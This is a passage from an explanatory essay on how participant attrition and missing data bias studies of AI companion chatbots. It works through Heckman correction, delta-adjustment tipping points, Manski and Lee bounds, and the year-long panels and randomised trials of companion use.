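In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which equals the person's probability of answering. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is close to zero for people who were almost certain to answer and grows as the probability falls, from 0.35 at 80% to 0.97 at 40%. The analyst first models who answers, then calculates λ for each respondent and adds it to the wellbeing regression as another variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, so the analyst can subtract the bias.

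This works poorly if the same variables appear in both equations. Suppose young users answer less often than older ones, and those who do answer report higher wellbeing. Young users may be happier, or only the happiest of them may have answered. The regression can separate the two explanations only by the curvature of λ, and *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) notes that λ is often close to a straight line over most of its range. The analyst therefore needs a variable that affects whether people answer but has no direct effect on their wellbeing. Economists call this condition the exclusion restriction.

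A randomised payment is a good candidate. Suppose researchers offer a random half of their participants $5 for the final survey and the other half $50. In the $5 half, 40% answer, with an average gain of 0.93 points. In the $50 half, 80% answer, with an average loss of 0.30. The halves were alike at the start, so if the payment doesn't change what people say, the gap of 1.23 comes from who answered. λ is 0.97 in the $5 half and 0.35 in the $50 half, a difference of 0.62, so each unit of λ adds about 2 points to the average. Subtracting 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 from the $50 half's average of −0.30 gives an average loss of 1.0 for all participants, including those who didn't answer.

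That last step relies on the bell curve, because nobody observed the average gain when everyone answers. The lower the response, the more the curve matters. Suppose the payments had raised response only from 20% to 40%, and the average gain had fallen from 1.80 to 0.93. Heckman's model would again give −1.0. Assuming instead that the average falls in a straight line as response rises would give −1.7, and both assumptions fit the two observed averages perfectly.

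Without a randomised payment, a suitable variable is hard to find. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, the economist David Lee (2008) looked for one in a large trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, but every recorded variable that predicted employment, such as education or criminal history, could also have affected wages. Companion studies have the same difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues used Heckman's model to correct for who donated chats, every variable in their response equation, such as relationship status, could also have affected wellbeing directly. *Non-compliance and missing data in health economic evaluation* (2019) warns that the exclusion restriction is untestable and tends to stay hidden from readers.

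The model's advantage is that it doesn't require outcomes to be missing at random. *Quality control, data cleaning, imputation* (2021) cites several simulation studies in which the model greatly reduced bias even when much of the data was missing. But researchers with real data may not have a valid exclusion variable, which the designers of a simulation can build in.

### Delta adjustment and tipping points

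In delta adjustment, the analyst openly chooses a number, delta, for how the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) defines delta as the difference in average outcome between people who did not answer and people with the same recorded facts who did. The analyst fills the gaps by multiple imputation, as if the outcomes were missing at random, then shifts every filled-in value by delta and repeats the analysis for a range of deltas. For a yes-or-no outcome, delta is added to the log-odds. If a missing user's imputed chance of being lonely is 50%, a delta that doubles the odds raises it to 67%.

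Suppose a trial loses 30% of the participants in each arm, and the companion raises wellbeing by 3 points if the missing people resemble those who answered. If the missing people in the companion arm in fact did d points worse than that assumption implies, they lower the arm's average by 0.3d, because they make up 30% of it, and the effect becomes 3 − 0.3d. The effect is 1.5 points at d = 5 and zero at d = 10. The tipping point is the value of d at which the conclusion changes.

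Some analysts instead look for the point where the effect stops being statistically significant, as *Remiod* (2022) describes. That point comes sooner. If the standard error stays at 1 point, the effect loses significance below 1.96 points, which it reaches when d is about 3.5.

The missing controls may also have done worse than expected. If their shortfall is c points, the effect is 3 − 0.3d + 0.3c.

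| Shortfall among the missing companion users (d) | Effect if missing controls did as expected | Effect if missing controls did 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| 5 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 15 | −1.5 | 0 |

*Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* reports that the evoke and evoke+ trials included two-way analyses of this kind. In the table, equal shortfalls cancel out because both arms lost 30% of their participants. In the trial by Tong and colleagues, 27% dropped out of the chatbot group and 9% dropped out of the waiting list, so a shortfall of 5 points among the dropouts in both groups would lower the estimated effect by 0.9 points.

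### How large a shortfall is plausible?

A tipping point of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary. If the standard deviation among people with the same records is 8 points, a shortfall of 10 puts the average missing person below about 89% of similar people who answered, which would be surprising. If the standard deviation is 20, the same shortfall puts that person below only about 69%, which is easy to believe. *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data* set the largest delta in its simulations at twice the standard deviation that remained after fitting its model. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters to patients on the questionnaire in use.

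Baseline data on people who dropped out also provide some evidence. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) calls it an essential first step to compare the starting characteristics of those who left and those who stayed, separately in each arm. In the trial by Tong and colleagues, those who left had started about 2.5 points more depressed. Imputation can adjust for this recorded difference, but the difference makes it more plausible that the two groups also differed in the same direction in ways nobody recorded.

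Very different outcomes can also produce the same average shortfall. A shortfall of 10 points might mean that every missing person did 10 points worse than expected, or that a quarter of them did 40 points worse and the rest did as expected. On a 100-point scale, the second case is plausible if a study loses a few people in crisis.

If the researchers know why some people left, they can use a different delta for each reason. Suppose 30% of the companion arm is missing, made up of 10% who withdrew because the conversations upset them and 20% who changed their email address. With a shortfall of 20 points for the first group and none for the second, the effect is 3 − 0.1 × 20 = +1. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) calls this flexibility an advantage of the method but warns that the data cannot inform the choice of delta.

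Delta adjustment can go wrong in the choice of deltas. *Non-compliance and missing data in health economic evaluation* reports that the values tried in studies may have little rationale, and describes a tool for collecting experts' opinions about the missing patients. Few experts have studied people who abandon AI companions, so expert opinion would be less useful here. An analyst who wants a reassuring result can also stop the range of deltas just short of the tipping point. One safeguard is to decide in advance how to interpret the results. For a trial of aphasia therapies, the *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial* commits the researchers to calling their results equivocal if plausible deltas overturn them.

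Reference-based imputation fills in missing outcomes using data from the control group, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a number. The *Statistical analysis plan for the PRO B study*, a trial of symptom monitoring in breast cancer, includes an analysis that fills in missing values for patients who drop out of the monitoring much as it does for the control group. In the example with 30% missing, the missing companion users would get the controls' average, and the effect would fall from 3 to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points.

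The assumption is that people who drop out end up as though they had never had the treatment. That is reasonable for someone who loses interest in a companion after a week, but not for someone who grieves for the companion or has lost touch with friends while using it, since she may end up worse off than the controls. It also makes little sense for people who ignored the survey but still use the app. The assumption makes harm look smaller too. For example, an effect of −3 would become −2.1.

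### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that 40% of users answer a survey and 60% of them have improved. Those people are 24% of all users. If none of the missing users improved, the overall share is 24%, and if all of them did, it is 84%. With response rate r and an improvement rate of m among those who answered, the true share lies between

rm and rm + (1 − r).

The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that the width of the interval equals the share of people missing, here 60 percentage points, however large the survey. The method also works for averages if the scale has a lowest and a highest score. If the 40% who answer average 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the average for everyone lies between 2.4 and 8.4. If the outcome has no upper limit, as with money spent on an app, the average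 has no upper bound.

These bounds assume nothing about the missing people, so they are usually too wide to be informative. In a trial, the uncertainty from the two arms adds up. If each arm loses 30% of its participants, the bounds on the difference in improvement rates are 60 points wide. They exclude zero only if the rates among those who answered differ by more than 43 points, which is a larger effect than anyone expects from a chatbot.

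*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the idea to an American presidential poll with a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional estimate of support for Donald Trump was 54.4%, give or take 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other 98.6% of voters, the estimate was 50.1%, with a total margin of error of 49.3 points. Assuming that non-respondents were no more likely than respondents to support Trump, and at most 10 points less likely, it was 49.5%, give or take 5.1 points.

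A study of AI companions could use similar limits. If the improvement rate among missing users is within 20 percentage points of the 60% among those who answered, between 48% and 72% of all users improved. If we assume only that missing users improved no more often than those who answered, the range is 24% to 60%.

Randomly assigning how users are contacted can narrow the bounds with less guesswork. Suppose researchers contact a random half of users by email and the other half by phone. By email, 60% answer and 75% of those have improved. By phone, 70% answer and 40% of those have improved. Counting first none and then all of the nonrespondents as improved gives bounds of 45% to 85% for the email group and 28% to 58% for the phone group. Both groups have the same true improvement rate, apart from chance, so it must lie in the overlap, between 45% and 58%. This reasoning fails if people answer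 more honestly by one method than the other.

### Lee bounds

Lee developed narrower bounds for trials in which one arm keeps a larger share of its participants than the other. These bounds don't require an exclusion variable or an outcome scale with limits.

Suppose each arm starts with 100 people. In the control arm 90 answer at the end, and in the companion arm 72 do. If being given a companion only ever makes people less likely to answer, then 18 of the 90 controls answered only because they were in the control arm. Their counterparts in the companion arm are missing. Removing those 18 would leave two comparable groups of 72, but nobody knows which 18 they are. Lee's method removes the 18 highest scores, then puts them back and removes the 18 lowest, which gives the two extremes. If r₁ is the higher retention rate and r₀ the lower, the share to trim from the better-retained arm is

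(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90 = 20%.

Suppose the 90 controls fall into five equal groups whose wellbeing changed by −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 points, and the 72 companion users changed by an average of +1.5. Comparing the two averages directly gives an effect of +1.5. Removing a fifth of the controls leaves 72, the same as the number of companion users. The remaining controls average −1 if the top fifth is removed and +1 if the bottom fifth is removed, so the effect is between +0.5 and +2.5. If changes can range from −10 to +10, worst-case bounds on the effect for everyone would run from −2.7 to +4.9.

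This gain in precision comes partly from answering a narrower question. The result describes only people who would have answered in either arm, about 72% of those who took part. It leaves out the 18% who dropped out because of the companion, and they may include the people it harmed most.

The rest comes from the assumption that assignment affects response in one direction only, which Lee calls monotonicity. Companions could easily violate it. One user might get bored with the companion and quit the study, while another might keep answering surveys to keep her free access. Heckman's response equation contains the same assumption, because it ranks everyone on one scale of willingness to answer and lets the treatment move them all in the same direction.

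Equal retention makes the problem harder to notice. In the trial described at the start, both arms lost 40% of their members and the companion showed a 2-point benefit, although its true average effect was 0. Lee's method would trim nobody and report +2. That estimate would be correct only if the same people would have answered in either arm, and even then only for those people. Monotonicity is generally untestable, but Lee suggests a partial check when retention is equal. If the people who answered in one arm differed before the trial from those who answered in the other, different kinds of people were responding.

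Lee bounds can be narrow even when most outcomes are missing, because the amount trimmed depends on the difference in retention between groups. In the Job Corps trial, wages were missing for people without jobs. At week 90, about 54% of wages were missing, yet the bounds put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, worst-case bounds ran from −75% to +80%, while Lee bounds ran from −3.7% to +11.2%. Larger differences in retention widen the bounds. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment that had to trim 24% of controls for one task and 29% for another. The effect on the first task stayed negative across the bounds, but the effect on the second could have been positive or negative.

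Recording more about people at the start can tighten the bounds, because analysts can then trim within groups of similar people, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains. Analysts can also let the direction of the companion's effect on dropout differ between groups, for example if it keeps lonely people in the study and drives others out. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) points out that this still requires the effect to run in the same direction for everyone within a group, and proposes a weaker assumption.

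### The dispute over wide bounds

Manski argues that researchers should start with the bounds that need the fewest assumptions and add only assumptions they can defend. He thinks outcomes are rarely missing at random when people drop out of a study, and that journals and the public encourage false precision by rewarding definite answers. A company might believe that its missing users have moved on happily, while a critic believes that they are in despair, but both have to accept that between 24% and 84% of users improved. To narrow that range, they would need to defend an assumption about the missing users or track them down and measure their outcomes.

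Statisticians who prefer a model with sensitivity checks reply that nobody believes the extreme cases. The worst case for a companion trial assumes that every missing companion user got the worst possible score and every missing control got the best. William Cochran helped to propose a worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he considered the resulting values too large to be useful. Lee made a similar complaint about the Job Corps bounds, which were almost as consistent with enormous harm as with enormous benefit. A tipping point gives a doctor or regulator a specific assumption to judge, such as whether the people who left could plausibly have done 10 points worse.

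Manski argues that people can make decisions with an interval. He recommends calculating each option's maximum regret, which is the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, and choosing the option with the smallest. If a companion's effect lies between −2.7 and +4.9, recommending it could lose at most 2.7 points per person and withholding it could lose at most 4.9, so the rule favours recommending it. But that decision depends entirely on the two extremes, which are the least believable values in the interval. The rule also gives a point of harm the same weight as a point of missed benefit, though a regulator may weigh them differently.

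Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches against the true values in *Selection in Surveys*. Statistics Norway had surveyed a random sample of adults about work during the COVID-19 lockdown, with randomised payments for answering, and linked the sample to official records that also covered non-respondents. Adjusting for many recorded characteristics removed little of the bias. Higher payments raised the response rate but increased the bias, because the extra respondents differed even more from the people who still didn't answer. Some existing methods gave very wide bounds that contained the true value, while others gave results that excluded it, sometimes under assumptions that had seemed weak.

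This happened because people failed to answer for two reasons. Some saw the invitation and declined because the payment was too low, while others never saw it. The two groups differed from the respondents in opposite directions, so no single scale of willingness could describe them both. When Dutz and colleagues modelled the groups separately, using the payments and the timing of reminder emails, their results were narrower and closer to the truth than the other methods' results.

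This is one survey about employment, but companion studies probably lose a similar mixture of people who avoid the questions and people who never open the email. The survey supports Manski's distrust of convenient assumptions. It also shows that a model can improve on the bounds if the study includes a feature, such as randomised payments, that reveals why people don't answer, but most companion studies have no such feature.

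*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* argues that bounds and tipping points are compatible, and the earlier trial illustrates why. If researchers assume that the missing companion users did between 0 and 5 points worse than expected, the effect of 3 − 0.3d lies between +1.5 and +3, which is itself a bound. Any disagreement is then about the limits of 0 and 5. Because so little is known about people who disappear from companion studies, researchers who choose such limits should print the worst-case interval beside the narrower one, so readers can see how much of the precision came from the assumption.

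## What do studies that follow users for a year show?

Two studies published in 2026 followed people for about a year, and both linked social use of chatbots to slightly worse outcomes later. Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI survey lost 63% of its participants, but the researchers published enough about those who left to show how attrition works in real data. The other study followed a broader group of adults, most of whom didn't use chatbots socially.

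### The Character.AI panel

Zhang and colleagues recruited 1,182 American users through Prolific between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 362 days later. In both surveys, people rated six statements about their wellbeing, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7. Both surveys also measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. The second survey added a question about time spent with other people in person.

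People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the first survey tended to have intensity 0.42 standard deviations higher at the second. One standard deviation of extra intensity at the second survey went with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for earlier wellbeing and use. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.03 between intensity at the first survey and later wellbeing. The indirect association was −0.02 for confiding and for companionship use as judged from people's own descriptions. When Zhang and colleagues used people's ratings of their companionship use instead, it was −0.01, which could be due to chance. Use at the first survey had no detectable link with later wellbeing except through continued use.

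These associations are very small. The spread of the six items implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the overall wellbeing score, so an association of −0.03 is about 0.04 of a point on the seven-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But all three measurements come from the same survey, so the same pattern would appear if people lost friends first and then turned to chatbots. To check the timing, the researchers replaced use at the second survey with simulated mixtures of earlier and later use. The association stayed negative but weakened as the mixtures gave more weight to earlier use. That would happen if only recent use affects wellbeing, but also if unhappy people turn to chatbots.

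### Who answered the second survey

Zhang and colleagues used a regression to find which facts from the first survey predicted who would return. The table converts three of the regression's coefficients into chances of returning, for someone whose chance would otherwise have been one in three.

| Measured at the first survey | Coefficient | Chance of returning if one standard deviation below average | Chance if one standard deviation above |
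|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of chatbot use | −0.46 | 44% | 24% |
| Wellbeing | −0.32 | 41% | 27% |
| Prolific tasks already approved | +0.70 | 20% | 50% |

Happier people were therefore less likely to return, whereas in the trial by Tong and colleagues, people who dropped out had started more depressed. Single people were more likely to return. They made up 41% of the original sample and 52% of those who answered again, so about 34% of those who didn't answer again were single.

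Most of the people missing from the second survey were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. This group was about 704 people, or 59.54% of the original participants. Of those still active, about 92% answered and only about 40 didn't.

An earlier Prolific sample lost fewer people. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* (2019), 262 of 331 participants in a vaccination survey were still active on the platform after about a year, and 254 of those 262 answered again. Active members responded at similar rates in the two studies, but 79% of the vaccination sample had stayed on Prolific, compared with about 40% of the Character.AI users.

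It is unclear why so many heavy users and happier people left Prolific. Some may have found better-paid work or had less time for surveys. Others may have agreed with every statement to finish quickly, which would have raised both their intensity and wellbeing scores. They may have lost access to Prolific after researchers rejected their work. The first group would be real users whose later wellbeing matters to the result, while the second group's answers would have been unreliable from the start.

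Heavier users were more likely to leave the study, but among participants who returned, heavier users were less likely to have stopped using the product (odds ratio of 1.95 for continued use). This differs from Eysenbach's expectation that the two kinds of attrition would occur together.

About a quarter of the people who answered had quit. The 743 non-respondents had been heavier users at the start, so if heavier use also predicted less quitting among them, fewer than a quarter of them quit. That is uncertain, because the odds ratio comes only from people who answered. Someone who got busier, for example, might have deleted the companion and stopped using Prolific in the same month.

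### Did users become less satisfied with their lives?

Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 participants at the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Because happier people were less likely to return, the average would have fallen even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

The first-survey average for the 439 alone would separate the two causes, but Zhang and colleagues don't give it. The table shows three possibilities that all fit the published averages.

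| First-survey average of those who returned | First-survey average of those who did not | Real change among those who returned | Fall due to who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.99 | 4.99 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4.70 | 5.16 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 4.41 | 5.33 | 0 | −0.58 |

The first row is unlikely because wellbeing predicted who returned. The second row requires a gap of 0.46 points between the two groups, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The coefficient of −0.32 for overall wellbeing suggests a gap of roughly that size, so changes in who answered could easily account for half of the fall.

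Scores on the individual statements also suggest that the two groups differed. Average scores on the four positive statements, about satisfaction, good feelings, belonging and support, fell by 0.26 to 0.68 points. Scores on the two negative statements, "I feel bad most of the time" and "I feel lonely", worsened by only 0.03 and 0.25 points. Losing people who agreed with every statement would produce this contrast, but so could a real decline in satisfaction without much extra distress.

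Average life satisfaction among all 1,182 participants could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. At the second survey, the average would be 2.3 if every non-respondent had the lowest possible score and 6.0 if every one had the highest. It would be unchanged from the first survey if non-respondents averaged 5.33.

This doesn't directly undermine the main finding, because Zhang and colleagues' wellbeing models compare people after adjusting for each person's earlier scores. The two averages reflect the questionnaire, and they aren't evidence that a year with a companion makes people less satisfied.

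### Could attrition produce the link with lower wellbeing?

Dropout could create a false link between heavy use and unhappiness if both heavy use and happiness at the time of the second survey made people less likely to answer it. Suppose a study follows 200 heavy users and 200 light users, the companion has no effect on happiness, and half of each group is happy at the second survey. Among the heavy users, 20 of the 100 happy ones and 40 of the 100 unhappy ones answer. Among the light users, 40 of the 100 happy ones and 60 of the 100 unhappy ones answer. Of those who answer, 33% of heavy users and 40% of light users are happy.

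The false link arises because happiness reduced the response rate by half among heavy users but by only a third among light users. If it had halved the rate in both groups, there would be no false link. If the heavy users who had the worst year had dropped out, the survey would hide harm instead. Adjusting for use and wellbeing at the first survey removes the bias that comes from how people were doing then, but not the bias that comes from what happened to them during the year. Even a little of this bias could create or erase an association as small as −0.03.

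Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for attrition bias using Heckman's model. Unlike their earlier correction for donated chats, this one included a variable that might affect only whether people answer, which was the number of tasks that researchers on Prolific had already approved for each person. They included this number in the response equation but not in the wellbeing equations.

Past approvals were the strongest predictor of return in this survey. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, likewise found that experience on the platform was the best individual predictor of who completed all five sessions.

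Past approvals may, however, be directly linked to wellbeing. A person who has completed thousands of paid surveys may be out of work, ill at home or short of money, all of which affect wellbeing. Time spent on surveys also leaves less time for friends. Adjusting for wellbeing at the first survey helps, but a long spell without work can keep lowering wellbeing during the following year.

The corrected models give some reason for this doubt. In the equation for time spent with others, the coefficient on λ was 0.18, so respondents who had seemed unlikely to return spent more time with people. On Heckman's interpretation, something unrecorded made people both sociable and likely to answer. But people who do a lot of surveys may just spend more time at home. The equation also doesn't adjust for wellbeing at the first survey, which is used to calculate λ, so the coefficient may partly reflect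 happier people seeing more of others. Under either explanation, λ isn't measuring selection bias.

In the wellbeing equation for intensity, the coefficient on λ was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.09. If past approvals are a valid variable, this is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that unrecorded reasons for answering had little to do with wellbeing. But two opposing errors could also leave the coefficient near zero. It would rise if frequent survey-takers were unhappier than their records predict, and fall if people who had a bad year were more likely to answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

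Randomly assigning payments would avoid the doubts about past approvals, but the difference between them would have to be large. In the Prolific experiment, raising pay from £6 to £9 an hour had no significant effect on retention.

### What it means to score leavers as zero

Keeping the 108 leavers in the main analysis was better than dropping them, but scoring their use as zero could misclassify some of them. Zhang and colleagues describe these people in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as having stopped using chatbots. If the first description is right, someone who moved her conversations to Replika or ChatGPT would count as a non-user.

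The zero also means different things on different scales. People rated how much they confided from 1 to 7, so a zero is lower than any answer they could give. Those who still used chatbots averaged about 4.9. If the 108 zeros went into the raw scores, the difference between quitting and staying would account for about two thirds of the variation. The analysis would then mostly compare people who quit with people who stayed, although it appears to be about how much people confide. The intensity score averages standardised items, for which zero normally means average use. If Zhang and colleagues assigned the zeros after standardising, they therefore treated people who had quit as typical users. They don't state whether they assigned them before or after.

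When Zhang and colleagues excluded the leavers, the indirect association between intensity and wellbeing doubled from −0.03 to −0.06, and the one for confiding grew from −0.02 to −0.06. If less use went with higher wellbeing all the way down to no use, the leavers would be among the happiest participants, and including them should have strengthened the associations. Including them weakened the associations instead, which suggests that leavers were less happy than the trend among current users would predict. The difference could also be due to chance or the scoring. Zhang and colleagues don't report the average wellbeing of the 108 leavers and the 331 remaining users at both surveys, which would be more useful than either version of the model.

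Excluding people who quit also affects the finding that relationships with chatbots became more companionable. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described them at least partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. If the same proportion of the 108 who quit had started out describing them that way, the number among all 439 would have fallen slightly, from about 229 to 217. That assumption is reasonable, because companionship use at the first survey did not predict who quit. The rise among people who stayed therefore doesn't show that companionship became more common among everyone who had been using chatbots a year earlier.

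Like the earlier Character.AI survey, this one included only people who had used the app for more than a month, and 49.5% had used it for over a year. For about half of the sample, the follow-up covered the second year of use or later. Their starting scores already included any earlier effect on their wellbeing, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when someone starts using the app.

### Folk and Dunn's four surveys

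Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, recruited adults whether or not they used chatbots. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys over 12 months. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, whether for conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at any given time. The study could therefore observe people before they started and after they stopped, as long as they kept answering.

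The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. People who felt less socially connected also used chatbots more later, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

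In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how stable the two measures are. Feelings of isolation change from month to month, while a person's sense of being socially connected is closer to a lasting self-image and harder to change. That is plausible, but the study was exploratory and found an effect on one measure of loneliness but not the other, so the effect may also be due to chance. Attrition doesn't easily explain the disagreement, because the same surveys included both measures.

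Attrition could still affect both results. Of the 2,149 people, 979 (46%) answered all four surveys, 466 (22%) answered three, and 704 answered only one or two. A person who answered once can't show any change, and only the 1,445 who answered at least three times could show the sequence of isolation, more chatbot use and then further isolation. The study would overstate the harm if people who took up a chatbot stopped answering because they had made friends, and understate it if they stopped because they had become badly isolated.

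The steady share of social users doesn't settle which happened, because the 26% to 30% could be the same people throughout or new users replacing those who left. If someone quit both the chatbot and the study, the surveys would not record that they had quit the chatbot. The surveys asked about events such as breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent, which could help explain who drops out, but people who stopped responding after such an event could not report it.

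The study gives better evidence than the Character.AI panel about the order of events because it has four measurements instead of two, but its evidence about companions in particular is weaker. Even if everyone had answered every survey, no wave would have included more than about 650 people who used chatbots socially, and some of them had only asked for advice.

### Panels of a few weeks or months

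Shorter studies usually lose fewer people, partly because they contact participants more often. In the Prolific experiment, 80% of people completed all five sessions when the sessions were a week apart, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart. *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025), a German study that was not about AI, lost 23% of its participants over six monthly surveys on loneliness.

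In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Of the 1,500 students who gave valid answers in the first survey, 1,200 could be matched across all three. Students who felt supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction at the next survey, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

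Hu compared the students who remained with those lost to follow-up and found no significant differences at the start. The largest difference was 0.125 standard deviations, just short of significance for groups of 1,200 and 300. This makes large differences at the start unlikely, but it doesn't show how the missing 300 fared afterwards. Course instructors sent out the surveys through class chat groups, which probably kept the response rate high. But this method may also have lost students who withdrew from their courses, some of whom may have been among the loneliest.

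A study's reported retention rate also depends on which group is used as the starting point. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. They invited back the 139 who had verified their use and shared records covering more than a month, and asked them to talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. The first session had 110 participants and the last had 84, a retention rate of 76%. But those 84 are 60% of the people invited and 28% of those first surveyed.

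Hwang and colleagues found that from the third week, participants' views of the plain chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companions. Attrition could have contributed to this. Suppose 84 people rated the plain chatbot half a point below their own companion, and the 26 who later dropped out rated it 2 points below. The average gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.5 points by the last week, even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the first and last ratings of those 84 people would show how much their views had changed, though the views of the other 26 in the last week would still be unknown.

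## Do randomised trials of companions avoid the problem?

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to the companion group at random, so that group can't be lonelier just because lonely people went looking for a companion. That removes a serious weakness of the surveys. But randomisation makes the groups comparable only at the start. At the end, researchers compare the people who are still taking part, which depends partly on who chose to stay.

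Attrition can bias a randomised trial even when both groups lose the same share of people. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a companion and 100 to word puzzles, and neither activity changes how lonely anyone is. Half of each group are isolated people who score 60 on a loneliness scale, and half are sociable people who score 40. In the companion group, 20 sociable people drop out because they find the conversations pointless. In the puzzle group, 20 isolated people drop out because they wanted company. Each group has lost 20%. The remaining companion users average (50 × 60 + 30 × 40) / 80 = 52.5. The remaining puzzle users average (30 × 60 + 50 × 40) / 80 = 47.5, so the companion seems to have made people 5 points lonelier.

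A careful analyst would catch this particular error, because the remaining companion users were already lonelier on the first day, and could remove it by comparing people with the same starting score. But suppose everyone had started at 50, and then half of each group had a bad month and their scores rose to 60, while the other half had a good month and their scores fell to 40. If the same numbers of people dropped out, the false difference would still be 5 points, and the first survey would show no sign of it.

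### What the trials compared and found

Some trials compare a companion with another activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports the 21-day trial with 183 participants that found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. The researchers asked half the participants to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day and the other half to play the New York Times's word games. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

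UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day they either chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed as a supportive friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. Those who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood than those who journaled, but they were no less lonely.

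Other experiments have been more favourable. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a companion reduced loneliness over a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than those who were not. Differences between the participants may explain some of the disagreement. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, says that most of the students in the UBC trial were not very lonely to begin with. PsyPost, however, describes a trial of Replika that recruited 120 severely lonely students and reported an improvement.

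A second kind of trial compares versions of a chatbot with one another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They asked participants to talk for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

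The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting. But people assigned to a voice chatted for longer, and adjusting for chatting time when the assignment itself changed it can make the randomised groups unlike each other again. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but it does report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Randomisation doesn't show that the extra use caused those outcomes, because people chose how much to chat, and those who were having a bad month may have chatted more.

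In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Participants also became sadder each week about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions. About 23% came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to part from it.

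Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that a month of use brought no discernible benefit, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a comparison with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, and participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

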